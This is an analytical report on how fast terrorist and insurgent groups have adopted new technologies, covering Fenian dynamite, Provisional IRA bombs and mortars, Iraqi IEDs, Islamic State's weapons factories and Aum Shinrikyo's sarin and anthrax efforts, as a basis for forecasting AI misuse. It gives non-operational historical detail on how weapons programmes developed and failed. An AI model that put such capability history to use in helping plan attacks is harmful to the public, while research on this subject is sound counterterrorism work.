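# How fast violent non-state actors adopt new technology, and what this implies for AI

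## What counts as adoption and how its speed is measured

Violent non-state actors are armed groups, clandestine cells and lone attackers who use violence for political or ideological ends and do not belong to a state. Drug cartels, which fight for profit, are usually treated separately. Few violent non-state actors invent their own technology. Most adopt what others made for other purposes, such as dynamite in the nineteenth century, messaging apps and camera drones in the twenty-first, and chatbots and image generators since about 2023. How long after such a technology appears do militants start using it, and how well do they use it?

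Some researchers describe terrorists as early adopters of technology, while others describe them as technologically conservative. These views seem to contradict each other partly because "adoption" can mean anything from a single failed experiment to a permanent unit with its own trainers and suppliers.

### Adopters, milestones and lags

A group that holds territory can run workshops, pay specialists and take its time testing equipment. *Understanding Terrorist Innovation* (Dass, 2026) notes that Islamic State, the jihadist group that ruled parts of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, developed most of its chemical weapons and drone programmes while it held land. A clandestine cell hides inside a state that is looking for it, and each purchase or practice run may give it away. A lone attacker can change plans quickly without having to persuade anyone, but has no colleagues to learn from and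 seldom gets a second attempt.

These differences affect where new methods come from. According to the Council of Europe's *Report on the emerging patterns of misuse of technology by terrorist actors* (2025), hierarchical groups are more likely to drive long-term innovation in attack methods, whereas loose online movements can innovate from the bottom up and respond faster to opportunities. The mix of actors also varies by region. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman and Margolis, 2026) describes formal groups growing in strength, especially in Africa, while the threat inside the United States comes mainly from lone actors and loose networks. Islamic State's achievements in Mosul in 2016 are therefore weak evidence of what a lone attacker in the United States will be able to do.

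Adoption can mean first use, effective use or routine use. First use is the earliest documented attempt by a violent non-state actor to use a technology, whether or not the attempt worked. Effective use achieves its purpose repeatedly, and the actor is willing to accept the money, effort and losses it takes each time. Routine use means that an organisation has given the technology its own people, training, supplies and rules, so that the skill survives the death or arrest of whoever introduced it. This last definition draws on research into how organisations learn. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) says an organisation has learned something only when it is "no longer dependent upon the original learner". That standard is hard to meet for groups that constantly lose members. A lone attacker cannot meet it, though an online movement can preserve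 instructions for the next attacker.

Decades can separate these milestones. Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear (2020), in *Terrorists and Technological Innovation*, trace militants' use of drones to 1994, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter for spraying nerve agent and crashed it. They date Islamic State's first known success with an armed drone to October 2016. Either year is a defensible date for when militants adopted drones. Dass, following the terrorism scholar Paul Gill, counts an idea as an innovation only once a group has fully implemented it, a rule that excludes the helicopter.

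The adoption lag is the time from a starting point to one of these milestones, and the choice of starting point matters as much as the choice of milestone. In a hypothetical example, engineers demonstrate a small wall-climbing robot in 2008. A company puts it on sale in 2014, and by 2017 it costs less than $500. A militant group forms in 2018, tries the robot in 2019 and fails, gets it working regularly in 2021, and has a trained robot unit by 2023.

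| Years counted from | To first use (2019) | To effective use (2021) | To routine use (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration (2008) | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Consumer release (2014) | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Price below $500 (2017) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Founding of the group (2018) | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The same history can yield a lag of one year or fifteen, depending on the starting date. Consumer release is the best default for most technologies, because few militants could have bought them earlier and the date is on record. Starting when the price falls below a threshold is easier to abuse, because an analyst who already knows the outcome can pick a price that makes the lag short or long. A lag measured from the group's founding reflects the group more than the technology.

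Discovery lag is the time from first use to reliable public evidence of it. If captured papers reveal the 2019 attempt only in 2022, the discovery lag is three years. A careful observer writing in 2021 would have reported that militants had shown no interest in climbing robots.

### Three models of adoption

Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues propose a "technology adoption curve" with four stages. In early adoption, a group tries a new consumer technology and mostly fails. During iteration, the group keeps experimenting and also benefits as the manufacturer improves the product for its ordinary customers. Breakthrough comes when the group's success rate rises sharply. The final stage is competition, in which companies and governments develop countermeasures and each side tries to stay ahead of the other. Iteration explains much of the speed of adoption. Militants do not pay for the engineering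 that makes a drone stable or an app easy to use, so their pace depends partly on the consumer market.

The curve is meant to stop officials from dismissing early failures. In October 2019 a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with home-made weapons that included 3D-printed parts. The weapons jammed three times. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to dismiss the method because of this, and they compare such attempts to the rough first product that a start-up releases to learn from its customers.

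That is a fair warning, but it makes the model hard to refute. From outside, a method that will never work looks the same as one in its early stage, and the stages have no fixed length. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues do say that the curve is not deterministic, since some groups never get past the first failures and others succeed brilliantly at once and then disappoint. But their two detailed cases are social media and drones, and militants eventually succeeded with both.

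In *Power to the People*, Audrey Kurth Cronin, a scholar of security and technology, argues that most violent non-state actors adopt a technology once it is sufficiently cheap, available, proven to work and easy to use, according to a summary by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. In the fuller version of her thesis, the technologies they favour are accessible, cheap, simple to use, transportable, concealable, effective, multi-use, mature, commercially available and customisable.

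The list rests on a distinction that *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin, 2020) draws between closed and open innovation. Closed innovation produces things like nuclear weapons and jet fighters, which are expensive, secret, and useless without specialists. Open innovation is commercial. Companies want as many customers as possible, so they make products that people can use and tinker with without understanding how they work. On this account, most of the wait between consumer release and militant use is the time a product takes to become cheap and easy to use. In the robot example, the years from 2014 to 2017 would count as the manufacturer's delay, and only the remainder as the militants'.

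Nobody has tested the ten traits empirically, as *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) points out, and there are clear exceptions. CREST describes Louis Beam, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Texas who in 1984 set up a computer bulletin board, the Aryan Nations Liberty Net, to spread white supremacist material. Fewer than a tenth of Americans owned a computer at the time, and Beam had to travel the country persuading sceptical comrades. A rule about what most groups do can still hold despite exceptions like Beam, but it doesn't help predict when a technology will first be used, because the first user may well be an enthusiast who ignores the thresholds.

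Dass's model covers factors inside the adopting group and enablers outside it. The internal factors are strategic (the group's goals, leaders and ideology), operational (its technical ability) and tactical (its access to hardware and materials, which depends on money and territory). The three external enablers are technological developments elsewhere in the world, knowledge transfer from other groups or from states, and adversity. Dass ranks knowledge transfer as the most important enabler because it turns an intention into a working capability. Some of the knowledge that has to pass from person to person is tacit, meaning practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey.

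This checklist is useful for explaining why two groups with access to the same technology behave differently. It does not measure how much each factor matters, and some factors, most clearly adversity, can both encourage and hinder innovation. According to Dass, adversity leads to innovation because a group short of weapons looks for substitutes. Yet the Council of Europe observes that groups in permissive surroundings have more freedom to innovate and often less need to. Pressure from the authorities gives a group more reason to change but less ability to do so, and the model does not predict which effect will be stronger.

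### Reasons to expect caution and reasons to expect speed

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups have reason to be cautious about new technology. Failure hurts a terrorist group far more than it hurts a company. A new type of bomb that does not explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and the testing that might have prevented the failure exposes the group to surveillance. The old methods also still work, so groups have little reason to gamble on unproven ones. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Byman and Subrahmanian still call terrorists "capable adopters" of technology that is already commercial, widespread, or proven by states and private firms.

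The opposite argument is that these groups must innovate to survive. Governments are trying to kill or capture their members, and rivals compete for the same recruits and money, so a group that keeps doing what its enemies expect will not last. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues call this the imperative to "innovate or die". The pressure is real, but writers on the subject have often overstated it. The Council of Europe repeats a famous estimate that 90 per cent of terrorist groups disappear within a year, then notes that more recent research puts the figure nearer 50 per cent. Groups that need to change may also be unable to. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues list obstacles that include habits reinforced by past success, layers of bureaucracy, and senior members whose standing depends on the old methods.

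The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different activities. Glazzard and colleagues argue from the history since the nineteenth century that terrorists take up communication technologies early (newspapers, then television, then social media) but in their attacks prefer whatever is cheap, easy and at hand. The consequences of failure probably explain much of the difference, since a propaganda video that nobody watches wastes an afternoon, while a weapon that fails may lead to the loss of the whole cell. The most important distinction in a forecast of "terrorist adoption of AI" is therefore whether it means adoption for propaganda or for attacks.

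### Two sources of error

Researchers write far more about the technologies that militants adopted than about those they didn't. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, showed in a study of suicide bombing how badly this can mislead. Robert Pape had examined groups that used suicide attacks and concluded that foreign occupation drove them to it. But suppose that 20 of 25 groups that adopted the tactic have a nationalist grievance, and so do 160 of 200 groups that never adopted it. The share is 80 per cent in both, so the grievance would not help predict which groups adopt suicide bombing.

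Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) tested whether nationalist or separatist motives, used as a proxy for a sense of occupation, affected whether a group adopted suicide bombing. Horowitz began with 823 groups active between 1968 and 2006 and kept only those with more than one attack and at least one death, which left 233 in the statistical tests. The motives had no significant effect. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA had them but did not adopt suicide bombing, and the Palestine Liberation Organization waited about two decades. Horowitz's own explanation, adoption-capacity theory, is that adoption depends on whether a group's organisation can absorb the new method.

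The same bias distorts estimates of speed. If five groups adopt a tool after three years and twenty others have not adopted it, the average lag of three years describes only a fifth of the groups. The other twenty have no lag to average, but any lag they eventually have will be longer than the time elapsed so far. Whole technologies can drop out of the average in the same way, and an accurate estimate of speed has to take them into account. Barack Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks in 2009, yet in May 2026 Glazzard and colleagues could find no destructive cyberattack that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation.

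Secrecy causes a different kind of error. Militants hide what they do, and police and intelligence services often keep what they learn to themselves, so the first public report of a method may come long after its first use. An analyst who dates adoption from that report will overstate the lag, and one who finds no report may wrongly conclude that the method was never adopted. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (2026), Broekaert and Clarke reject the common belief that extremists nearly always outpace the authorities, but they attribute the small number of documented plots involving chatbots to limited visibility rather than an absence of plots. They are right that visibility is limited, since many foiled plots never become public. But this leaves the true number unknown, so the evidence cannot rule out that it is close to the documented one.

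### How people reach AI

For AI, both the starting date and the discovery lag depend on how the user accesses the model. Most people send questions over the internet to a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which runs on computers that the provider controls or rents. The provider can therefore apply safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering what goes in and out, monitoring conversations and banning accounts. It may also hold a record of what a user asked, which investigators can sometimes obtain later.

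Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. Qwen and Llama are well-known families of such models. People with suitable hardware can run a model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the questions or answers and has no account to close. Others use a copy run by a third party, which can monitor their use when the developer cannot. The supply of models does not limit their use. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models available for download on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026.

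Sources disagree somewhat about how good these models are. CSIS judges that the most recent ones are probably not far behind the large companies' models, while Broekaert and Clarke describe locally run models as often significantly less powerful. Both may be right, since the strongest open-weight models need far more computing power than a laptop has, and the ones that fit on a laptop are weaker.

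A new AI capability can thus have two release dates. Users of a hosted frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, get it the day the provider releases it, as far as the safeguards allow. Users of open-weight models get it when a downloadable model catches up, which may be months later. If they run the model on their own computers, the developer has no log showing when they first tried to use the capability.

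## Home-made bombs: dynamite, the Provisional IRA and Iraq

Militants have made their own bombs for about a century and a half, so there is plenty of evidence about what happens after the first attempt. These bombs, which soldiers call improvised explosive devices (IEDs), are assembled outside the arms industry from whatever explosive is available. From the Irish dynamiters of the 1880s to Islamic State, militants usually built a first bomb soon after deciding to. They took much longer to make bombs that worked dependably and did not kill their makers, unless they already had experienced people.

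### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel developed dynamite as a tool for civil engineering. *Scientific warfare or the quickest way to liberate Ireland*, an article by the historian Niall Whelehan in History Ireland, dates the invention to 1866. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) describes an early use by the Russian revolutionary group People's Will, which killed Tsar Alexander II with it in 1881. In January that year the Fenians, Irish nationalists who planned and paid for their campaign from the United States, began setting off bombs in British cities. Violent groups were therefore using dynamite within fifteen years of its invention.

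The Fenians spent little of that time learning to make bombs, and most of the delay after 1875 came from an argument about whether to bomb Britain at all. Kenna's *One skilled scientist is worth an army* traces their campaign to a September 1875 letter proposing a fund for attacks on British property. Many Fenians thought such attacks dishonourable, and the movement's founder, James Stephens, called the idea "the wildest, the lowest and the most wicked conception of the national movement". In 1880 Jeremiah O'Donovan Rossa and Patrick Crowe lost patience with the hesitation of Clan na Gael, a rival Fenian organisation, and launched their own dynamite campaign. The first explosions followed within about a year.

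At first the dynamiters shipped their bombs from America, but then British detectives began watching the ports. So Rossa's group began teaching volunteers to make bombs from materials they could find in Britain, and by June 1882 it was running a "dynamite school" in Brooklyn. The chief instructor, Professor Mezzeroff, was supposedly a Russian expert but, according to Kenna, was really an Irishman called Smith or Rodgers. He sold a bomb-making manual through Rossa's newspaper, lectured to audiences of about 150, and promised to win Ireland's independence with a thousand volunteers.

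The school produced few competent bombers, though its manual was read more widely. Kenna counts at least four of its students active in Britain and Ireland by the early 1880s. The most able, Thomas Mooney, evaded the police and later taught alongside Mezzeroff, but two others were caught and testified against their comrades. History Ireland judges that the school failed, since the bombs did little damage and the movement was full of informers.

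Wikipedia's *Fenian dynamite campaign* counts four people killed, including bombers, and 86 injured in the bombings of 1881 to 1885. In 1867, Fenians had tried to blow a hole in the wall of Clerkenwell prison in London to free one of their leaders. They used too much gunpowder, killing twelve people and injuring more than a hundred. Even with a school and a manual, the dynamite campaign killed and injured fewer people in four years than that one gunpowder explosion. The dynamiters did get better at coordinating attacks, and in January 1885 they set off near-simultaneous explosions at the Tower of London and in Parliament.

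Dynamite suited weak organisations. The Italian anarchist Carlo Cafiero, quoted in Whelehan's *The Dynamiters*, wanted "minute bodies or groups" armed with dynamite to replace mass insurrection. If adoption depends on what an organisation can absorb, as Horowitz argues, such a weapon should spread quickly. It did, but mainly where people could obtain it. According to Hammes's review of Cronin's book, Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory.

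That pattern doesn't prove that supply was the limit, because explosives factories served mines, railways and industrial cities, where many of the strikers and anarchists also lived. The effect of regulation is better evidence. According to Hammes, dynamite bombings fell in Europe because of controls on explosives but continued in the United States, which failed to regulate them. He says anarchists and trade unionists carried out 216 bombings there between 1867 and 1934.

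### The Provisional IRA

The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland, broke away from an older organisation in 1969 and agreed to a lasting ceasefire in 1997. It was making bombs within months of the split. Military Wiki's *Chronology of Provisional Irish Republican Army actions (1970–79)* records that in June 1970 a bomb exploded in Derry while IRA members were assembling it, killing three of them and two young girls. Two years later, on Bloody Friday, the IRA set off 22 bombs in under two hours and killed nine people. By then it could make bombs in large numbers, but its members were still dying in accidents.

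Knowledge (XXG), a mirror of Wikipedia, reports that premature explosions killed many IRA members in these years and that the IRA responded by centralising the manufacture of the main components, which meant that fewer people had to master the most dangerous work. Much of that work was done in the Republic of Ireland, beyond the reach of British troops. Early in the conflict, the British Army estimated that 90 per cent of bombings with home-made explosive originated there. The risk of premature explosions fell but did not disappear. *A troubling cost*, a study of republican murals, describes a memorial in Belfast to Patricia Black and Frankie Ryan, who died in England in 1991 when their bomb went off too early. By then the IRA had been making bombs for two decades.

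The IRA's home-made mortars are the clearest example of how long it can take to make a weapon reliable. *Aptitude for Destruction*, a study of how terrorist groups learn by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the IRA wanted mortars because the security forces had fortified their bases and police stations. The group's engineers reportedly began with military reference books, which are explicit knowledge, the kind that can be written down and handed over. Some of the early shells flew far off course and landed in residential areas and schools, others failed to explode, and some blew up in the tube and killed the people firing them.

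The engineers watched what went wrong, changed the design and tried again. Some cells specialised in mortars, and knowledge of how to make and use them eventually spread through the organisation. In 1985 a mortar attack on the police station at Newry killed nine officers, and in 1991 another hit the prime minister's residence at 10 Downing Street. By the time of the Newry attack, sixteen years after the Provisional IRA's founding, mortars had met the test for routine use, because making and using them no longer depended on whoever had built the first one.

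To keep a skill for that long, the IRA had to replace the people who had it. *Who Were the Volunteers?* (Gill and Horgan) used 39 variables on 1,240 former members from 1970 to 1998, and found that members' social backgrounds and operational roles both changed over the period. Competence also varied from place to place. *Killing Range* (Asal, Gill and colleagues, 2015) compared the IRA's brigades and traced differences in how deadly they were to how each was organised. The date given for the IRA mastering a technique may therefore be the date its best unit mastered it.

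The longest technical contest was over bombs that the IRA set off by radio. RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007) describes a "stepwise technology race" in which the security forces first used transmitters that made the bombs explode early, then developed more sophisticated jammers that blocked the signal. The IRA changed its signals, tried other kinds of trigger and sometimes went back to older methods without radio, which it could do quickly because they required nothing new.

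Specialists mattered more when the IRA wanted to regain the advantage. According to Covert History (2025), a commentator's website, a member of the South Armagh brigade's technical team telephoned an American contact in 1988 for help against the "electronic shield" that protected British patrols and helicopters. He was then a doctoral student in the United States. The IRA was one of the most experienced bomb-making organisations in the world, but it still needed outside expertise nearly twenty years into the conflict.

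Some countermeasures changed how the IRA attacked. RAND cites the view that the group took up sniping in response to the army's success at jamming. Ireland also changed its farm fertiliser to a type that was harder to make into explosive. This reportedly led to fewer bombings, although the IRA's bomb-makers eventually found a way to use the new type. Both measures hindered the IRA, and these effects would be left out if we counted only its successful adaptations. Gill (2017), in *Tactical Innovation and the Provisional Irish Republican Army*, plotted the group's radical changes in bomb technology on a timeline, with the drivers of each, to identify when these changes were numerous.

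The IRA may not have been typical. Scholars have drawn many of their general ideas about terrorist groups from it, partly because its inner workings are so well documented, but RAND calls it "exceedingly sophisticated" compared with most such groups. *Understanding and Reducing the Ability of Violent Nonstate Actors to Adapt to Change*, a broader RAND study by Vasseur, Serena and colleagues, examined 15 groups, including the IRA, Islamic State and two drug cartels. It divided each group's history into periods of roughly five years and counted how many of 46 kinds of change the group made in each.

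On average, groups in the study made about five kinds of change in the period when they emerged, then between 15 and 19 in every later period, with no sign of slowing down. These averages suggest something different from the study's headline finding, that most adaptation happens in a group's first five years. That finding may mean only that groups become adaptable early. The counts cover new alliances and changes in motive as well as weapons, and the study did not assess whether a change helped. It also included no group that lasted less than ten years. So although the study is good evidence that surviving groups keep changing, it does little to show that new groups quickly become competent.

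### Iraq after 2003

Iraqi insurgents had much less to learn than the IRA did. According to HistoryNet, Iraq was overflowing with leftover ordnance and unemployed former soldiers who knew how to use it after the United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. Those soldiers were the experienced teachers that the Brooklyn school had lacked, and many of the explosives were factory-made. *The single most effective weapon against our deployed forces* (Atkinson, 2007) reports that American officers were already talking in 2003 about breaking up bomb-making cells before they could plant anything.

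The contest over jamming also moved much faster than in Northern Ireland. According to the Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*, American troops in Afghanistan in 2001 had only a few short-range jammers. By late 2002 the US Navy had developed a better one, the Acorn, but bombers soon learned to switch frequencies. The army then adapted a system called Warlock Green, which could explode a bomb prematurely, but before long militants defeated that too. A defence executive said the militants "were able to outstrip" the countermeasures every time. The army had been using Warlock Green for some time by May 2004, so two generations of equipment had come into use in under two years.

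Insurgents in Iraq, like bombers in Northern Ireland, sometimes returned to an older method, running a wire to the bomb. In April 2005 The Washington Times (2005) reported from confidential Pentagon documents that jammers worked in some cases, but that insurgents had adapted by using wires or choosing signals that were harder to block. Wires also exposed the bomber, since American patrols learned to follow them back to houses. Small Wars Journal, quoting Atkinson's reporting, says that in early 2006 radio-controlled devices still made up 70 per cent of IEDs in some areas, and that American forces kept a vast spreadsheet of the frequencies in use.

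Bomb-makers responded to heavier armour in a similar way. *You can't armor your way out of this problem* (Atkinson, 2007) describes how, on 3 August 2005, the deadliest roadside bomb that American troops had yet faced in Iraq exploded beneath a 26-ton armoured personnel carrier. Officials in Baghdad and Washington realised that such buried bombs could destroy any combat vehicle the United States had.

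Even so, the countermeasures helped protect troops. Jason Shell, a US Navy bomb disposal officer, gives the most useful figures in *How the IED Won* (2017). Early in the Iraq war it took about five IED attacks to cause one American casualty. Armour, jammers and other protection eventually raised that to 20, so the average attack caused a quarter as many American casualties. In both Iraq and Afghanistan the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40 per cent to 60 per cent by the end of 2011, so the share they missed fell by a third.

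Shell nevertheless argues that insurgents kept the advantage because bombs were so cheap. A device costing $265 could disable an armoured vehicle costing $525,000. Five attacks cost the insurgents $1,325 in devices and twenty cost $5,300, about 1 per cent of the price of one vehicle. These figures leave out the bombers' own losses, which were considerable. In 18 months the Pentagon's counter-bomb body, the Joint IED Defeat Organization, supported operations that killed or captured 691 people it classed as high-value terrorists. The Defense Department had set up the organisation in 2006 to make IEDs so expensive and risky that insurgents would turn to something else. Six years later, government auditors found that it still had no strategic goals for measuring its results.

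Shell attributes the eventual fall in bombing in Iraq mostly to factors other than equipment. Attacks fell sharply from June 2007, six months into an increase in American troops and as Sunni tribesmen began working with them against the insurgents. Shell concedes that the effect of the raids on bomb-making networks is hard to separate from the effect of these changes. In Afghanistan, the number of attacks needed to cause a casualty fell from 14 to 11 through 2010 despite the same years of investment in countermeasures, which supports the broader argument. Casualties per device are an imperfect measure of adoption, because they depend on where soldiers go and how they travel as well as on the bomb-makers' skill.

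### Weapons and training from states

A state can give militias weapons that they could not have developed themselves. In Iraq the main example was the explosively formed penetrator, a roadside bomb that could pierce heavy armour. American commanders accused Iran's Quds Force, the branch of the Revolutionary Guards that works with foreign militias, of supplying these weapons to Shia militias, and Iran denied it. If the commanders were right, the militias' rapid progress is better evidence of Iranian engineering and smuggling than of how fast an unaided group can learn. The same difficulty arises with the Houthis in Yemen. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, has documented continuing Iranian technology transfers to them, including for drones.

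Training may last longer than supplies, because a sponsor can stop sending the components for a weapon but cannot take back what it has taught. RAND cites an estimate that some 20,000 Tamil militants from Sri Lanka had received insurgent training in India by the mid-1980s, most of it in dedicated camps. India cut back its support later in the decade, but the largest group, the Tamil Tigers, went on fighting until 2009. RAND found that they met virtually every Sri Lankan security measure with a response that was at least its equal.

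### Islamic State's factories

Islamic State made its own weapons on a larger scale than any earlier insurgent group is known to have done. It grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, one of the groups that began fighting American troops soon after the invasion. According to HSToday, an Islamic State document from as early as 2013 called for local military factories so that the group would not depend on arms dealers. In June 2014 the group captured Mosul, one of Iraq's largest cities, which gave it the space, machinery and workers to carry out this plan.

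Investigators from Conflict Armament Research entered the eastern edge of the city with the Iraqi army in November 2016 and examined six production sites. Their report, *Standardisation and quality control in Islamic State's military production* (2016), describes several factories working to precise technical guidelines under central control, with systems for checking quality and managing stock. The factories made tens of thousands of weapons, which were consistent even though the raw materials varied. Von Hein's *'IS' weapons production unprecedented* quotes James Beavan, one of the organisation's experts, as saying that the quality was "way beyond what we have seen before" from an insurgent force. Most of the weapons were mortar bombs, though Islamic State also made rockets and, later, munitions for drones.

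Investigators inspected Islamic State's factories less than two and a half years after the group captured Mosul, which is very fast for production on this scale. Measured from the start of the insurgency in 2003, reaching that scale took about thirteen years, close to the sixteen between the IRA's founding and the Newry attack. The longer figure is the better guide to what a new group could do, because Islamic State had inherited a decade of bomb-making experience before it captured Mosul.

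The discovery lag was also long. *ISIS becoming more sophisticated in weapons production, report finds* (Bangor Daily News, 2016) says that Conflict Armament Research had studied Islamic State's weapons for roughly 30 months and had called their manufacture "quasi-industrial", but dropped the phrase as too weak after its investigators saw the factories. Weapons recovered from a battlefield had shown them what the group could make, but not how well it had organised the work.

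This system kept working under attack for a while, since some of the mortar rounds found in eastern Mosul dated from October 2016, after the Iraqi assault on the city had begun. But it could not survive the loss of territory. IBTimes UK's *Industrial scale of Isis weapons manufacturing in east Mosul revealed* reported that when Iraqi forces took the Gogjali district that November, more than 5,500 rockets, mortar rounds and other items were still there at various stages of production. Vasseur and colleagues recommend denying armed groups territory as well as military materials, and these factories support that advice because a clandestine cell could not have hidden anything so large.

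## Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons

Islamic State could build weapons factories because it controlled a city, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, built a chemical weapons plant in a peaceful country with a working police force. It had money, land, trained scientists and about five years to work. Yet its biological weapons are not known to have harmed anyone, and its nerve agents killed just over twenty people, far fewer than its leader wanted.

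The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012), a study published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his team interviewed former members, some of them on death row. Prison rules limited each interview to an hour and forbade recording. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, declined to take part, so our knowledge of its failures comes largely from his colleagues and rivals, above all Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who treated the sect's leader and helped with both programmes.

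### The sect and its resources

Shoko Asahara started Aum as a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984. It had about 4,000 members by the end of 1989. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Those who joined as monks and nuns gave it everything they owned. Asahara's inner circle included Endo, who had done graduate work on viruses, Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, and Hideo Murai, a physicist who directed much of the weapons work. In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it tax advantages and legal protection against state interference.

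By then members had already strangled a follower who wanted to leave. That November they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. An Aum badge was found at the scene, but the sect continued to operate.

Aum turned to mass killing after losing an election. In February 1990, Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in a campaign that cost about $7 million. Asahara won 1,783 of roughly half a million votes and decided that the public was not worth saving.

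### Botulinum toxin and anthrax

That spring Endo began searching in the wild for the bacterium that produces botulinum toxin. Danzig and colleagues estimate that the sect brewed as much as 450 tonnes of liquid, most of it the medium for growing bacteria. Between March and July 1990 members released it in and around Tokyo 20 to 40 times. Their targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the sect noticed the releases.

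Members had good reason to suspect that the liquid was harmless. One slipped into a tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Nakagawa tested it on two or three thousand mice and saw no toxic effect, although some mice died, which left him unsure. Bleek thinks the sect most likely never obtained or isolated the right bacteria. Other microbes had also contaminated the tanks.

In October 1990 police arrested three of the sect's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know about the weapons, but Aum expected a raid and dismantled its facilities. Endo's programme did not resume until 1992, when it turned to anthrax.

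This time Endo obtained a harmless strain that vets use to vaccinate animals, probably through a contact at his old university. Two senior members told Danzig's team that those involved knew it was a vaccine strain but believed Endo had made it lethal by "genetic engineering". Later genetic analysis of a surviving sample showed that he had not. The sect again began mass production without establishing that its product could kill anyone.

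In the summer of 1993 members sprayed tonnes of the material from a building in a residential part of Tokyo, and later from trucks. They could have bought a powerful sprayer in Europe, but it would have taken two months to arrive, so Asahara told them to build one. It broke down repeatedly, and Nakagawa recalled it spouting like a whale. Neighbours complained of the smell and the police collected samples, but according to Bleek, nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack in 1995. The discovery lag was therefore nearly two years.

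### Sarin

The chemical programme started faster. In June 1993 Murai asked Tsuchiya to study chemical weapons, supposedly so the sect could defend itself against them. Tsuchiya read the scientific literature in a university library and within about a month had made 10 to 20 grams of sarin, a nerve agent that German chemists had developed half a century earlier.

Murai then ordered 70 tonnes of sarin. Members worked around the clock on a factory called Satyan 7, which eventually employed about 100 of them. The United Nations later put the cost of the building and its contents at $30 million, more than four times what the sect had spent on the election. The factory never produced any sarin, and all the sarin that Aum used came from laboratories. Nakagawa blamed the factory's managers, who had tried to run a laboratory process at industrial scale without redesigning it.

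The sect first used sarin in November 1993, in a failed attack on the leader of a rival religious movement. For a second attempt in December, Murai designed a truck to spread the agent. A member named Takizawa, who was converting the vehicle, warned that it would catch fire, but Murai told him to build it anyway. The truck caught fire, and one of the two attackers needed antidotes to survive.

The next truck worked better, and on 27 June 1994 members used it to release sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who seemed likely to rule against the sect in a lawsuit. The wind carried the sarin towards neighbouring homes. The judges survived, but eight other people died, one of them in 2008. Danzig and colleagues report 200 injured, while other counts exceed 500. Police suspected one of the victims, who kept weedkiller at home.

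In November 1994, after an accident at the factory, police found traces of sarin production in the soil outside. The news became public on 1 January 1995, and Aum spent the next two months destroying its chemicals and hiding equipment. Japan had no law against making poison gas, so the police needed evidence of some other crime before they could act. They planned a raid for 22 March. The sect found out, and on 18 March its leaders decided to attack the Tokyo subway before the raid could happen.

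Members made a fresh batch of sarin from an ingredient that Nakagawa had hidden. It was about half as strong as the sarin used at Matsumoto. On 20 March, five attackers carried eleven bags of it onto trains and managed to pierce eight. Prosecutors at first counted 11 dead and 3,796 injured. The figures later rose to 13 and 6,252, and recent counts include a fourteenth death. Most of the 6,252 are people who sought compensation, and Danzig and colleagues think probably only a few hundred had severe physical injuries.

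Aum also tried to assassinate individuals with other chemical agents. Bleek writes that these attempts consistently failed, but according to the chronology in Danzig's study, the sect killed a man with the nerve agent VX in December 1994.

The chemical programme went from its first sample to its first use in about four months, and to its first deaths in less than a year. It never reached effective use, because the Matsumoto attack missed its targets and the Tokyo attack in practice ended the weapons programmes.

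### Why chemistry went better than biology

Danzig and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two weapons programs to tacit knowledge. A trained chemist could learn to make sarin mainly by reading. Growing and preserving an unfamiliar microbe was more like learning a sport or a foreign language, where books help only up to a point. At the study's launch, Danzig said, "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Endo had trained in virology. Chemists can also test a product's potency quickly, whereas tests of biological agents are slower and harder to interpret.

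Bleek counts only one other known attempt by a non-state actor to make and spread an airborne biological weapon, the anthrax posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001. GoTech's *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, from the University of Maryland, attributes those letters to a very highly trained researcher at the leading US biodefence laboratory. One case is weak evidence, but it fits Danzig's explanation.

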